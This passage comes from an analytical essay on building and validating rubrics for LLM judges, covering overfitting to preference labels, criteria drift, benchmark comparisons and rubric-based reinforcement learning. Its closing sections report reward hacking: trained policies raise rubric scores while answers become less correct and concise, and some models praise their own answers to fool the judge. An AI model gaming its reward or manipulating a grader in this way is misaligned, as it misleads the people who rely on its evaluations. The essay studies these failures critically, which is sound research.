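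Jia and colleagues also tested the refined guideline on four benchmarks that share no pairs with the search. For two of them, they report how the score changed when they restored the experts' original guideline and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On RewardBench 2, which covers factual accuracy, safety, mathematics and other skills, the score fell from 90.7 to 85.4. On the Chinese part of PPE Preference, which consists of real users' votes between chatbots' answers, it fell from 82.3 to 74.6. If the search had only fitted noise in its 2,000 labels, the refined guideline would have had no advantage on these benchmarks.

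The guideline may have transferred because its advice is general. The simplified version that Jia and colleagues publish has about ten broad headings, with advice such as putting the most important information first and not inventing facts. Such general advice cannot contain much information about the labels of individual pairs.

Some of the improvement may have other explanations. The comparison with the original guideline used the same judge model that had scored candidates during the search, so the new wording may partly suit that model. On PPE, the system also used an extra guideline for the domain; without it, the system scored 80.9. To write the extra guideline, Jia and colleagues examined where verdicts differed from human labels and had experts approve the changes, which uses much more information than an overall accuracy score. They tried to prevent overfitting by allowing only abstract,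 reusable principles and checking the result on held-out data from the domain. The gain of 1.4 points is about 17 of the roughly 1,200 pairs in the test, few enough that it could be luck.

Jia and colleagues also used the benchmarks to compare features of their system, such as whether the judge lists differences before writing criteria. If they used the results to choose features, the benchmarks became part of the search too. But a few such choices could hardly account for gains of 5 to 8 points.

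### Why reused tests have often held up

The theory of adaptive data analysis describes what could go wrong, and researchers have checked whether it does in machine learning benchmarks with long histories of reuse. One such benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

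Recht and colleagues concluded that this large drop probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because of severe overfitting. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to build on. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point that a model had gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones.

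Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a more direct comparison. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and the organisers use another part only once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The exceptions tended to involve small test sets or data that the organisers had not divided at random.

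One likely reason is that entrants, unlike the developer in the voting example, usually have some grounds to expect a change to help before they test it. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They found that image classifiers make the same mistakes much more often than their accuracies alone would imply, so testing one more model reveals little new about the test set.

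The possible overstatement also depends on the number of answers to choose from. *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that reusing a test set can inflate scores less when a classifier must choose among many categories. With two categories, an attacker who learns the accuracy of k classifiers on n examples can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With m categories, the possible inflation is smaller by a factor of roughly √m, as long as k is not too large. ImageNet has this protection because it has 1,000 categories, but preference data lack it because a judge comparing a pair of answers has only two choices.

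Preference collections are often smaller too. Jia and colleagues had 2,000 pairs, while the usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so at the same level of accuracy, chance errors in their measurements are about five times as large. An automated search can also test thousands of candidate rubrics without Kaggle's daily submission limits, and it can train the model that edits them directly on the scores.

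Similarity between models, however, may limit overstated accuracy even more in rubric searches than it does on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues used one judge throughout the search, and that judge has its own preferences whatever the guideline contains, so its verdicts may change little from one version to the next. Suppose two versions of a guideline give different verdicts on only 5 per cent of 2,000 pairs. If the versions are equally good, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, compared with about 1.6 points for two unrelated rules that guess at random. A language model's edits also tend to be plausible advice, more like a Kaggle entrant's changes than randomly generated rules.

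The ImageNet and Kaggle results therefore make severe overfitting unlikely for a search like Jia and colleagues', which edits a short list of general principles. They are weaker evidence against overfitting in a search that adds a narrow criterion whenever doing so raises accuracy by a fraction of a point, and that ends with a weighted sum of hundreds of criteria. Such a rubric would work much like the vote of 200 random rules, and 60 per cent agreement with the 2,000 pairs used to build it would be no evidence that it could judge new ones.

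## What happens when people set criteria after seeing the candidates?

A search can fit criteria to chance errors even when nobody prefers a particular answer. But people often have a favourite before they decide which criteria matter, and their criteria may shift to favour it. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) studied this in *Constructed Criteria* by asking participants to assess applicants for police chief. Some applicants were street-smart and others well educated, and the researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of strengths.

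Participants rated a strength as more important to the job when the male applicant had it, but not when the female applicant had it. They did not think the men were tougher or better educated than women with the same description.

The bias appears only when the people who saw a street-smart man are compared with those who saw a street-smart woman. Someone who says that a police chief needs street experience may well be right, and no one could fault that answer on its own. The bias wasn't obvious to the participants either, since those who shifted their criteria in the man's favour tended to consider themselves more objective.

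Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found much the same in six studies of gender or racial bias in hiring and university admissions. Participants inflated the value of whichever qualifications favoured their preferred candidate. This let them choose by gender or race while appearing unbiased, even to themselves. In some of the studies, participants favoured a group they did not belong to, so this behaviour doesn't depend on loyalty to one's own group.

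Which group benefits can also vary. *REVERSAL*, a summary by one of the researchers involved, describes three large replications of a well-known experiment on hiring in science. The original found a bias against women, but all three replications found a bias against men. The replications did not examine hiring criteria, but they are a reason not to assume that evaluators today would shift their criteria to favour the male candidate for police chief rather than the female one.

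### Committing to criteria first

In another of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the biased choices and were not just excuses added afterwards. The researchers withheld gender, so the closest equivalent for rubrics is hiding the label from the writer. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the writer should also avoid reading the answers.

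It is less certain why people shift their criteria. Evaluators may want a man to get the job, or they may expect a man to be better at it. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, designed a large replication of the police chief study to help separate explanations like these. They threatened some participants' self-image and boosted others', reasoning that if motives drive the shift, it should grow after a threat and shrink after a boost.

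They also examined wishes and expectations using data from Charles Ebersole's (2019) experiment on child care. Participants read about studies comparing home care with day care. One study had assigned children at random, and another had matched similar children statistically. Participants who learned the results immediately tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. This bias disappeared among participants who had to say which method was more valid before seeing any results.

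Some participants believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people favour the method that gives the result they hope for, but in Ebersole's data they favoured the method that agreed with what they already believed. Tierney and colleagues planned this analysis after the data were in, but it suggests that Lipton's worry about a motive for fudging is too narrow. An expectation can bias people's standards even when they would prefer it to be false, and telling a rubric writer which answer won creates a very strong expectation.

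Judging a method by its results can be rational, as Tierney and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that home care is better than day care and 50 per cent sure that a study's method is sound. A sound method gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 50 per cent. If the study finds that day care is just as good, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the method is sound from 50 to 34 per cent, and the probability that home care is better from 80 to 63 per cent. Someone who dismisses the study and stays at 80 per cent has made only the first adjustment. Similarly, a trustworthy label is some evidence for a criterion that agrees with it, but a writer who never treats a criterion as evidence against a label can't discover that the label is wrong.

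Committing to criteria has had mixed results in a much larger test. Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, invited researchers to submit ways of making evaluators fairer. Participants accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each application had four scores and a photograph, and half the applicants had slightly better scores than the rest. Without any help, participants held attractive applicants to a lower standard.

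Roy and colleagues tested 30 methods in the first round, with 11,196 participants. They measured two outcomes for each method and expected about three false successes by chance, so they retested the promising methods on new people, much as a developer would use held-out data. The table shows the second-round results for methods based on explicit criteria. The gap is the difference between the bars for less and more attractive applicants, in standard deviations of the evaluators' judgments. A gap of zero would mean equal treatment.

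| Method, second round | Correct decisions | Gap favouring attractive applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| Own criteria: "Criteria from Mean Values" | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Own criteria: "Single-Criterion Exercise" | 65.0% | 0.06 |
| Own criteria: "Criteria from Min-Max Values" | 66.7% | 0.10 |
| Supplied criteria: "Two-Out-of-Three Rule" | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Supplied criteria: "Criteria Reinforcement Exercise" | 73.7% | 0.01 |
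| Supplied criteria: "Propositional-Statistical Learning" | 64.5% | 0.00 |

Two of the three methods in which people set their own criteria noticeably reduced favouritism, but none of the three made decisions more accurate. The third method, which used minimum and maximum values, cut the gap from 0.10 to 0.04 in the first round, but most of that benefit disappeared with new participants. People who relied on a single criterion treated applicants more equally but made more mistakes. Committing to criteria can stop people from adjusting them to suit a favourite, but it doesn't make poor criteria better.

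The large gains in accuracy came from two of the rules researchers supplied. The researchers knew what information the applications would contain and that all four scores counted equally, which someone writing criteria for an open-ended request cannot know. The experiment is also an imperfect test of setting criteria in advance, because participants saw every application for one second before they began deciding, and the contest allowed parts of a method to come after that preview.

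### Hypotheses written after the results

Scientists can fit hypotheses to results, much as evaluators fit job criteria to candidates. In 1998 the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher who HARKs presents a hypothesis that came from the results as if they had held it all along. Kerr worried that this makes chance findings look like confirmations and hides the failed hypothesis from readers. He did not object to exploring data openly for new ideas.

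Registered reports are designed to prevent this. Researchers submit their hypotheses and methods to a journal before collecting the data, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

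Better hypotheses could hardly explain the ordinary papers' success on their own. The expected share of positive results is:

$$P(\text{positive})=\pi\,(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\,\alpha$$

Here π is the share of hypotheses that are true, 1 − β is the chance that a study detects a true effect (its power), and α is the chance of a false positive. With 90 per cent power and the usual α of 5 per cent, a success rate of 44 per cent would mean a little under half the hypotheses were true. No value of π gives 96 per cent, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90 per cent of the studies would succeed.

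Something must therefore be filtering or reshaping the results, but we cannot tell from the comparison how much of this is HARKing. Imagine 100 studies, of which 44 support their original hypotheses. If journals publish all 44 but only two of the failures, 96 per cent of the published papers are positive even though nobody has changed a hypothesis. If journals publish all 100, but researchers write new hypotheses to fit the results of 52 failures, the figure is also 96 per cent. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked would have the same effect.

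Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, since the journal has promised to publish whatever the results. Many registered reports are replications, often of findings that somebody doubts. No one assigned studies to the two formats at random, so part of the 52-percentage-point difference may come from what the researchers chose to test.

Rubric datasets can reach perfect agreement with their labels in two ways. One is to discard the rubrics that disagree with the labels, as Liu and Wang did, which resembles a journal rejecting negative results. The other is to write the criteria after seeing the label, which resembles HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

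### Criteria that people discover by looking

The duties of a police chief don't depend on who applies, so an evaluator has little excuse for revising them halfway through. Requirements for a piece of writing can be harder to foresee. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models write criteria for a model's work. The model had to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants had up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, had them grade outputs as good or bad, and then searched for automatic checks that matched their grades.

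Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe two forms of it. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had.

Hashtags caused much of this. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags as entities, but it didn't specify whether the model could list "Nike" from a tweet that contained "#Nike". One participant wanted the company left out, while another only wanted the hash sign removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign and so suited only the second participant. Neither reading of the prompt is wrong, and participants realized they had to choose one when they saw the outputs.

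A second example looks more like rationalisation. Two participants began by requiring that every extracted item be a proper noun and marked down any output that broke this rule. After seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. They may have realised the original rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. The study has no independent measure of quality that could show which.

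Sticking to a criterion also caused problems. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. A judge tuned to match those grades would learn a standard the participant no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because some criteria depended on how the particular model behaved, and a new model could behave differently. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings did not settle.

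This goes further than a study of nine people doing much the same task can establish. The participants did not foresee all their criteria, but some of them might have with more experience of the task. Most had also started from criteria suggested by a language model, so their first lists were not necessarily their own best attempts. The hashtag example is still convincing because it doesn't depend on the number of participants. It shows that a person can have a definite preference about a case but no reason to state it until the case comes up.

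Some evidence suggests that human involvement produces more useful criteria. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an automatic system on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria the researchers had chosen, caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49 per cent. Each set wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good ones. Two of the researchers had already graded every description, so the criteria may have been fitted to that collection. On summaries of medical conversations, the two systems did equally well.

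### Learning or overfitting?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) more carefully separated the criteria people write before seeing answers from the changes they make afterwards. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services each wrote criteria for three prompts in dietetics or mathematics, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease. They then read three answers to each prompt and could revise their criteria or add new ones. Five language models did the same tasks.

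The experts wrote many criteria before seeing an answer. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, and one gave a formula for daily fluid intake. This counts against the idea that people can write useful criteria only after reading outputs. Yet all three groups wrote or revised about as many criteria in the second stage as they had written in the first.

The experts wrote about different things after seeing the answers. Beforehand, the dietitians had no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The 0.6 counts only new or revised criteria, so the drop doesn't mean that the dietitians had abandoned their earlier ones. They may simply have covered the point already.

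Some additions drew on knowledge that the answers lacked. When an answer about weight loss recommended diets that one dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other additions rewarded features the answers already had. After reading answers with clear headings and bullet points, experts, lay people and models all wrote criteria that rewarded such formatting. The models rarely added any other kind of criterion at this stage, and Szymanski and colleagues found that the models wrote none in response to errors or gaps.

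The models' criteria could therefore require answers to contain a fault. When the task was to give a hint to a student stuck on an equation, one teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but a model that had read the same answers wrote a criterion requiring a breakdown of the next steps.

Szymanski and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting to the outputs at hand. They did not test whether the later criteria led to more reliable scores. The growing agreement between the groups doesn't settle the question either, because everyone working on a prompt read the same three answers. Agreement would be expected whether people had learned something true about the task or had all been impressed by the same features of those answers, such as bullet points.

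They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and return later to look for errors and omissions, and that models contribute only at the first stage. They cite the advice that teachers write a rubric before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers also often update their rubrics while marking, when they notice common errors. A teacher can do both, provided they use the new rubric to regrade the work they have already marked.

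Researchers could test whether new criteria reflect learning or overfitting by giving two groups different outputs for the same prompt. If both groups independently wrote the same new criterion, it would be more likely to reflect the task than a quirk of one set of outputs. A criterion that only one group wrote could still be valid, since a group that never saw an answer recommending the paleo diet would have no reason to forbid it. Researchers could instead show the criterion to dietitians who had seen neither set and ask whether it belongs in the rubric.

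A more direct test is to apply the old and new criteria to fresh outputs, with experts grading those outputs independently. Suppose the original criteria agree with the experts on 70 per cent of outputs. The revised criteria agree on 85 per cent of the outputs that prompted the revision but only 72 per cent of fresh ones. Then 13 points of the apparent 15-point gain came from fitting the first set. If the revised criteria agreed with the experts on 83 per cent of fresh outputs, most of the gain would be real learning.

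When someone relaxes a criterion, as with the proper nouns, it also matters whose work benefits. Researchers could test this with Uhlmann and Cohen's swap, telling some evaluators that the outputs came from their own system and others that the same outputs came from a competitor's. If evaluators accept "most" instead of "all" only when they think the outputs came from their own system, they are making excuses for it.

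These tests work less well for criteria that express a personal preference. An expert can't say whether "Nike" belongs in the list if that depends on what the user wants the list for. Researchers could still return a week later with new outputs and ask whether the person stands by the criterion. A changed answer would show that the criterion wasn't stable, but not which version was wrong.

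## Do rubrics informed by the answers judge better?

A fair test would keep the judge and the test pairs fixed and change only what the rubric writer can read. Jia and colleagues came closest when they removed parts of their system, which writes criteria from the differences between two unlabelled answers. The same model, Qwen3-235B, judged every version. The table gives their reported accuracy against the benchmarks' labels.

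| What the model sees or does before writing criteria | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Sees the prompt and both answers | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Sees both answers and lists their differences (full system) | 90.7 | 82.3 |

The prompt-only version writes a rubric in one step and applies it to the answers in another. The full system must list up to five decisive differences and rate the importance of each before it writes any criteria.

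Writing rubrics after seeing the answers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on RewardBench 2 and 5.1 on PPE. Listing the differences between the answers added another 1.8 and 1.7 points, respectively. The listing step accounts for the smaller part of the improvement, although Jia and colleagues emphasise it. Its effect on PPE is small enough to be due to chance, but it also helped on two other benchmarks.

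The two versions differ in more than what the model can see when it writes the criteria. The prompt-only version works in two steps, while the full system writes its criteria and gives its verdicts in a single reply, so the extra accuracy could come from the model's own opinion of the answers. To rule this out, researchers could have one model write criteria after reading both answers, then instruct a second model to judge the answers by those criteria alone.

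Jia and colleagues also report no results for judging without a rubric, which matters because a rubric can make a good judge worse. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 per cent across the categories of three general benchmarks when it judged without a rubric, but only 78.5 per cent when it had to write one from the prompt and judge by that alone. Presumably its judgments without a rubric drew on features of the answers that the rubric did not cover. Showing the answers to the rubric writer may help mainly by bringing those features back into the judgment.

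Ties also complicate the comparison. The full system called 20.1 per cent of PPE pairs "Same". Its reported accuracy is above the 79.9 per cent it could have reached if those counted as errors, so Jia and colleagues must have left ties out or given them some credit. A version that called more of the hard pairs "Same" could therefore look more accurate, and they report the share of "Same" verdicts only for the full system. They also used several strong judge models to help flag obvious errors in the PPE labels, and this may favour whichever version judges most like those models.

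The full system beats the prompt-only version by 4.5 and 6.8 points, differences that are probably too large to be chance. This is good evidence that this judge agrees with labels more often when it can read the answers before settling on criteria, but weaker evidence that the criteria themselves are better.

### What people can write without seeing the answers

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges do with rubrics from different writers. They assembled 1,147 labelled pairs of answers from existing collections and had human experts write a rubric for each prompt. Each judge then compared the answers in each pair under three conditions: no rubric, a rubric it had written from the prompt, and the human-written rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the seven judges.

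| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven, human rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. The experts had not read the answers when they wrote their rubrics, so that cannot explain the gap. Two annotators independently wrote criteria using only the instruction, under a rule against criteria that depended on a particular answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The team later spot-checked some of the rubrics against held-out model answers.

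The human and machine rubrics were therefore both written from the prompt alone, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure the value of seeing the answers. It does show that a rubric written this way can work very well if its writer knows what to ask for.

One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate, which is clear without seeing any answers. The human rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent over one that asked for the rate.

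Letting the models write more rubrics did not help much. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash scored about 57 per cent however many of its own rubrics they sampled, but 75.4 per cent with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose theirs to be difficult for models. They kept a pair if the prompt made complex demands, if judge models made at least two errors while reasoning about it, or if the losing answer looked more impressive because it was at least one and a half times as long as the winner, better formatted or more confident. This selection lowers the models' scores, and two of the judges in the table did worse than chance without a rubric. Newer models may also write better rubrics.

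### Knowing which criterion matters

The experts' advantage may come more from choosing criteria than from thinking of them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured the two abilities separately in legal and financial reviews of companies. For each of four test tasks, their system read the task and its documents, but no answers, and produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria. On average, these covered 87.6 per cent of what senior practitioners had put in their own rubrics.

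The system then chose 60 criteria without seeing the practitioners' list. It ranked candidates by how closely they resembled other candidates, and its selection covered only 34.9 per cent of the list. A selection made with access to the list covered the full 87.6 per cent. The test included only four tasks, the ranking rule was crude, and the model that wrote the criteria also decided which ones matched. Still, the result suggests that labelled answers could help even a writer with plenty of ideas, because they indicate which criteria tend to decide a comparison.

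*Support Vector Rubrics* uses labels in this way. Its label-aware writer proposes criteria for pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference collection, and the system merges them into a shared bank of about a thousand. It then learns from some 36,600 labelled examples how much each criterion should count. For a new prompt, it picks six criteria from the bank before reading any answer. It compares answers a and b by calculating:

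$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b)$$

Here α_i(x) is the relevance of criterion i to prompt x, which a small network estimates from the words in the prompt. The weight w_i is the criterion's general importance, which is the same for every prompt. The judge sets z_i to 1 if only answer a meets the criterion, −1 if only answer b does, and 0 if both or neither do. It then adds 0.25 to z_i if a is better on that criterion, or subtracts 0.25 if b is better. If the total is positive, a wins.

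The rice answers A and B can be compared on three criteria, with invented values for α times w: a safe time limit (0.6), help with reheating (0.3) and clear headings (0.1). A meets only the first criterion, and B meets the other two. The total is 1.25 × (0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1), or 0.25, so A wins. If all three criteria counted equally, B would win by two to one.

After each round of training, the system looks for pairs that it ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin. For each of these pairs, a model writes a plausible but worse alternative to the preferred answer, and the rubric writer proposes criteria that are missing from the bank. The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the cases nearest the boundary determine where it lies.

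The system's verdicts on new pairs count as predictions. On Zhang and colleagues' pairs, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the system was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.0 per cent for the judge using its own rubrics and 83.1 per cent using human ones. The 0.3-point gap between the system and the human rubrics means little, because Zhang and colleagues had used slightly different procedures with the same judge and measured 56.4 per cent with its own rubrics and 84.7 per cent with human ones. The system's advantage over the judge's own rubrics also held when the judge changed. With the bank frozen, five judges averaged 80.6 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent using their own rubrics.

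Most of this advantage depends on the learned weights. Accuracy fell to 64.3 per cent when the six selected criteria had equal weight, yet the highest-weighted criterion alone reached 81.5 per cent. Asking the writer for general descriptions of a good answer, instead of contrasts between the two answers, lowered accuracy by 9.3 points to 73.5 per cent, still far above the judge's own rubrics.

It is less clear what the weights have learned. Coding and STEM questions make up almost half of the benchmark, but only 32 of roughly 45,700 selections from the bank were criteria about code, and two were about STEM. The system therefore judged most coding questions without any criterion about code, and was right on 83.4 per cent of them. It relied instead on criteria from other categories, many of them general, such as accuracy, conciseness and coverage.

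General criteria may do unusually well on this benchmark because so many of the losing answers are long or elaborately formatted. In one of the paper's published cases, the deciding criterion penalizes unrequested expansion, which would often pick the winner in such pairs whether or not length was the real problem. The paper does not report how well a rule that always chose the shorter answer would do, which would show how much this matters. Some of the benchmark's pairs also come from HelpSteer3. Training examples that shared long runs of words with the test data were removed, but this cannot remove habits that the annotators brought to both.

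On three more general benchmarks, the learned criteria hardly improved on free judgment, averaging 87.2 per cent against 87.0. In RewardBench 2, they raised accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5 to 81.9 per cent but lowered it on safety questions from 83.3 to 72.4. According to the paper, HelpSteer3 contains few examples of refusals, so the system had little material for learning good safety criteria.

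Liu and colleagues also found gains on new pairs, but the gains were uneven. Training on label-aware rubrics raised their average across ten tests by 12.4 points, and more than half of that came from two parts of RewardBench 2. In those two parts, accuracy rose from 44.0 to 82.2 per cent on staying relevant to the question and from 8.1 to 34.4 per cent on following precise instructions. On the chat questions in RM-Bench, it rose only from 63.9 to 65.7 per cent. On HealthBench, a medical test, a version trained on science data scored 68.3, compared with 51.8 for the untrained model.

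The larger commercial models that supplied the training rubrics and verdicts averaged 71.3 on the ten tests, slightly above the trained model's 70.1. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the smaller model learning to imitate them. To measure how much seeing the answers helped, Liu and colleagues would have needed to train a second model on rubrics that the same writer produced from the prompts alone.

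### From better verdicts to better training

All these results measure agreement with labels on fixed pairs of answers. They don't establish that a policy trained to satisfy the criteria will improve. Jia and colleagues tested this more directly by training the same starting policy with three different rewards: one from a conventional reward model, one from a judge that used their guideline to score each answer separately, and one from the full system.

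| Test of the trained policy | Conventional reward model | Guideline, answers scored separately | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
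| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The full system did best on average, beating the conventional reward model by 2.9 points, but about 70 per cent of that lead came from one test, JudgeMark-v2. Its average lead across the other four tests was about 1.0 point, and it came last on EQ-Bench.

Jia and colleagues did not train a policy with prompt-only criteria, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the answers made the reward better. They also do not name the conventional reward model, which may have been much weaker than the 235-billion-parameter judge in their own system. The full reward also includes automatic checks of requirements such as word limits, which could improve instruction-following on their own. The middle column of the table is a closer comparison because it uses the same guideline as the full system, but the 1.9-point difference between the two could come from comparing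 answers side by side, from basing criteria on the differences between the answers, or from both.

Jia and colleagues report that the policy also expressed more emotion and took clearer positions than the one trained with the conventional reward model, which they regard as an improvement. Their guideline rewards empathy, vivid metaphors and "golden sentences", so the policy may simply have learned to supply these. Jia and colleagues show a few examples but do not measure whether users prefer the new style.

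Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on their judge's verdicts. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 for policies trained with two other reward models. On InfoBench, a test of detailed instructions, it scored 83.0, a little below the 84.1 of a policy trained with the *Checklists* method, which uses no preference labels. These benefits are modest compared with the judge's own gain of 12 to 16 points in accuracy. The experiment is also an easy test of the criteria, because DPO uses fixed pairs and the policy cannot keep producing new answers that exploit a weakness in the rubric.

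Other evidence also suggests that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to the policy it will produce. Karkehabadi and colleagues cite two 2025 studies to support the claim that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs need not predict the policy's quality. In experiments by Lai and colleagues and by Liu and Wang, a judge about as accurate as its rivals, or more accurate, still made a policy worse on outside tests.

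Sets of criteria with similar accuracy can also disagree often. The learned criteria of *Support Vector Rubrics* and the human rubrics were almost equally accurate on the 1,147 pairs, but on 307 of them only one of the two was right. In one such case, a user asked for help polishing a personal statement for graduate school. The learned criteria scored a bulleted list of suggestions above the revised statement because they rewarded structure and coherence, and none of them measured whether the answer had done the task. This is one error on a benchmark, but in training the same criteria could reward a policy for giving advice every time a user asked for finished work. The paper did not test its criteria as a training reward.

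## Why not fix the criteria before training begins?

Experts can write very good rubrics from the prompt alone, so a developer could have them write the criteria before training and keep the criteria fixed throughout. Nobody could then fit the criteria to the policy's answers. The strongest objection is that any such rubric is incomplete, and that training pushes the policy to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

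Rezaei and colleagues put the objection in mathematical form. They suppose that an answer's true quality U is a weighted sum over every criterion that matters, of which the rubric contains only some:

$$U(x,y)=\sum_{j\in E}w_j\,c_j(x,y)+\sum_{j\in I}w_j\,c_j(x,y)$$

E is the set of criteria in the rubric and I is the set of missing ones. The reward measures only the first sum. Each training update follows a gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. Rezaei and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the ideal gradient, g_U, and the one that the rubric produces, g_R:

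$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\ \leq\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^{2}}\ \sum_{j\in I}|w_j|$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, so it doesn't cover adding a false one.

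The actual difference may also be much smaller than the limit. An omission does the most harm when meeting the listed criteria makes the missing ones harder to meet. If the rubric for the rice question rewards a time limit and advice on reheating but has no criterion about length or accuracy, the policy can raise its score by adding sections, whatever else they contain. Some faults are also hard to foresee. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge.

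### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects a policy when the rubrics stay fixed. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Language models had generated the rubrics with the help of reference answers, but without any answers from the policy in training.

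A policy can gain undeserved reward because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is inadequate. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained some policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models then graded the same answers. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of newly credited criteria early in training and 65 per cent by the end. The most common error was giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

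Using a stronger judge did not solve the second problem. The panel compared answers from the original model with those from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
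| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

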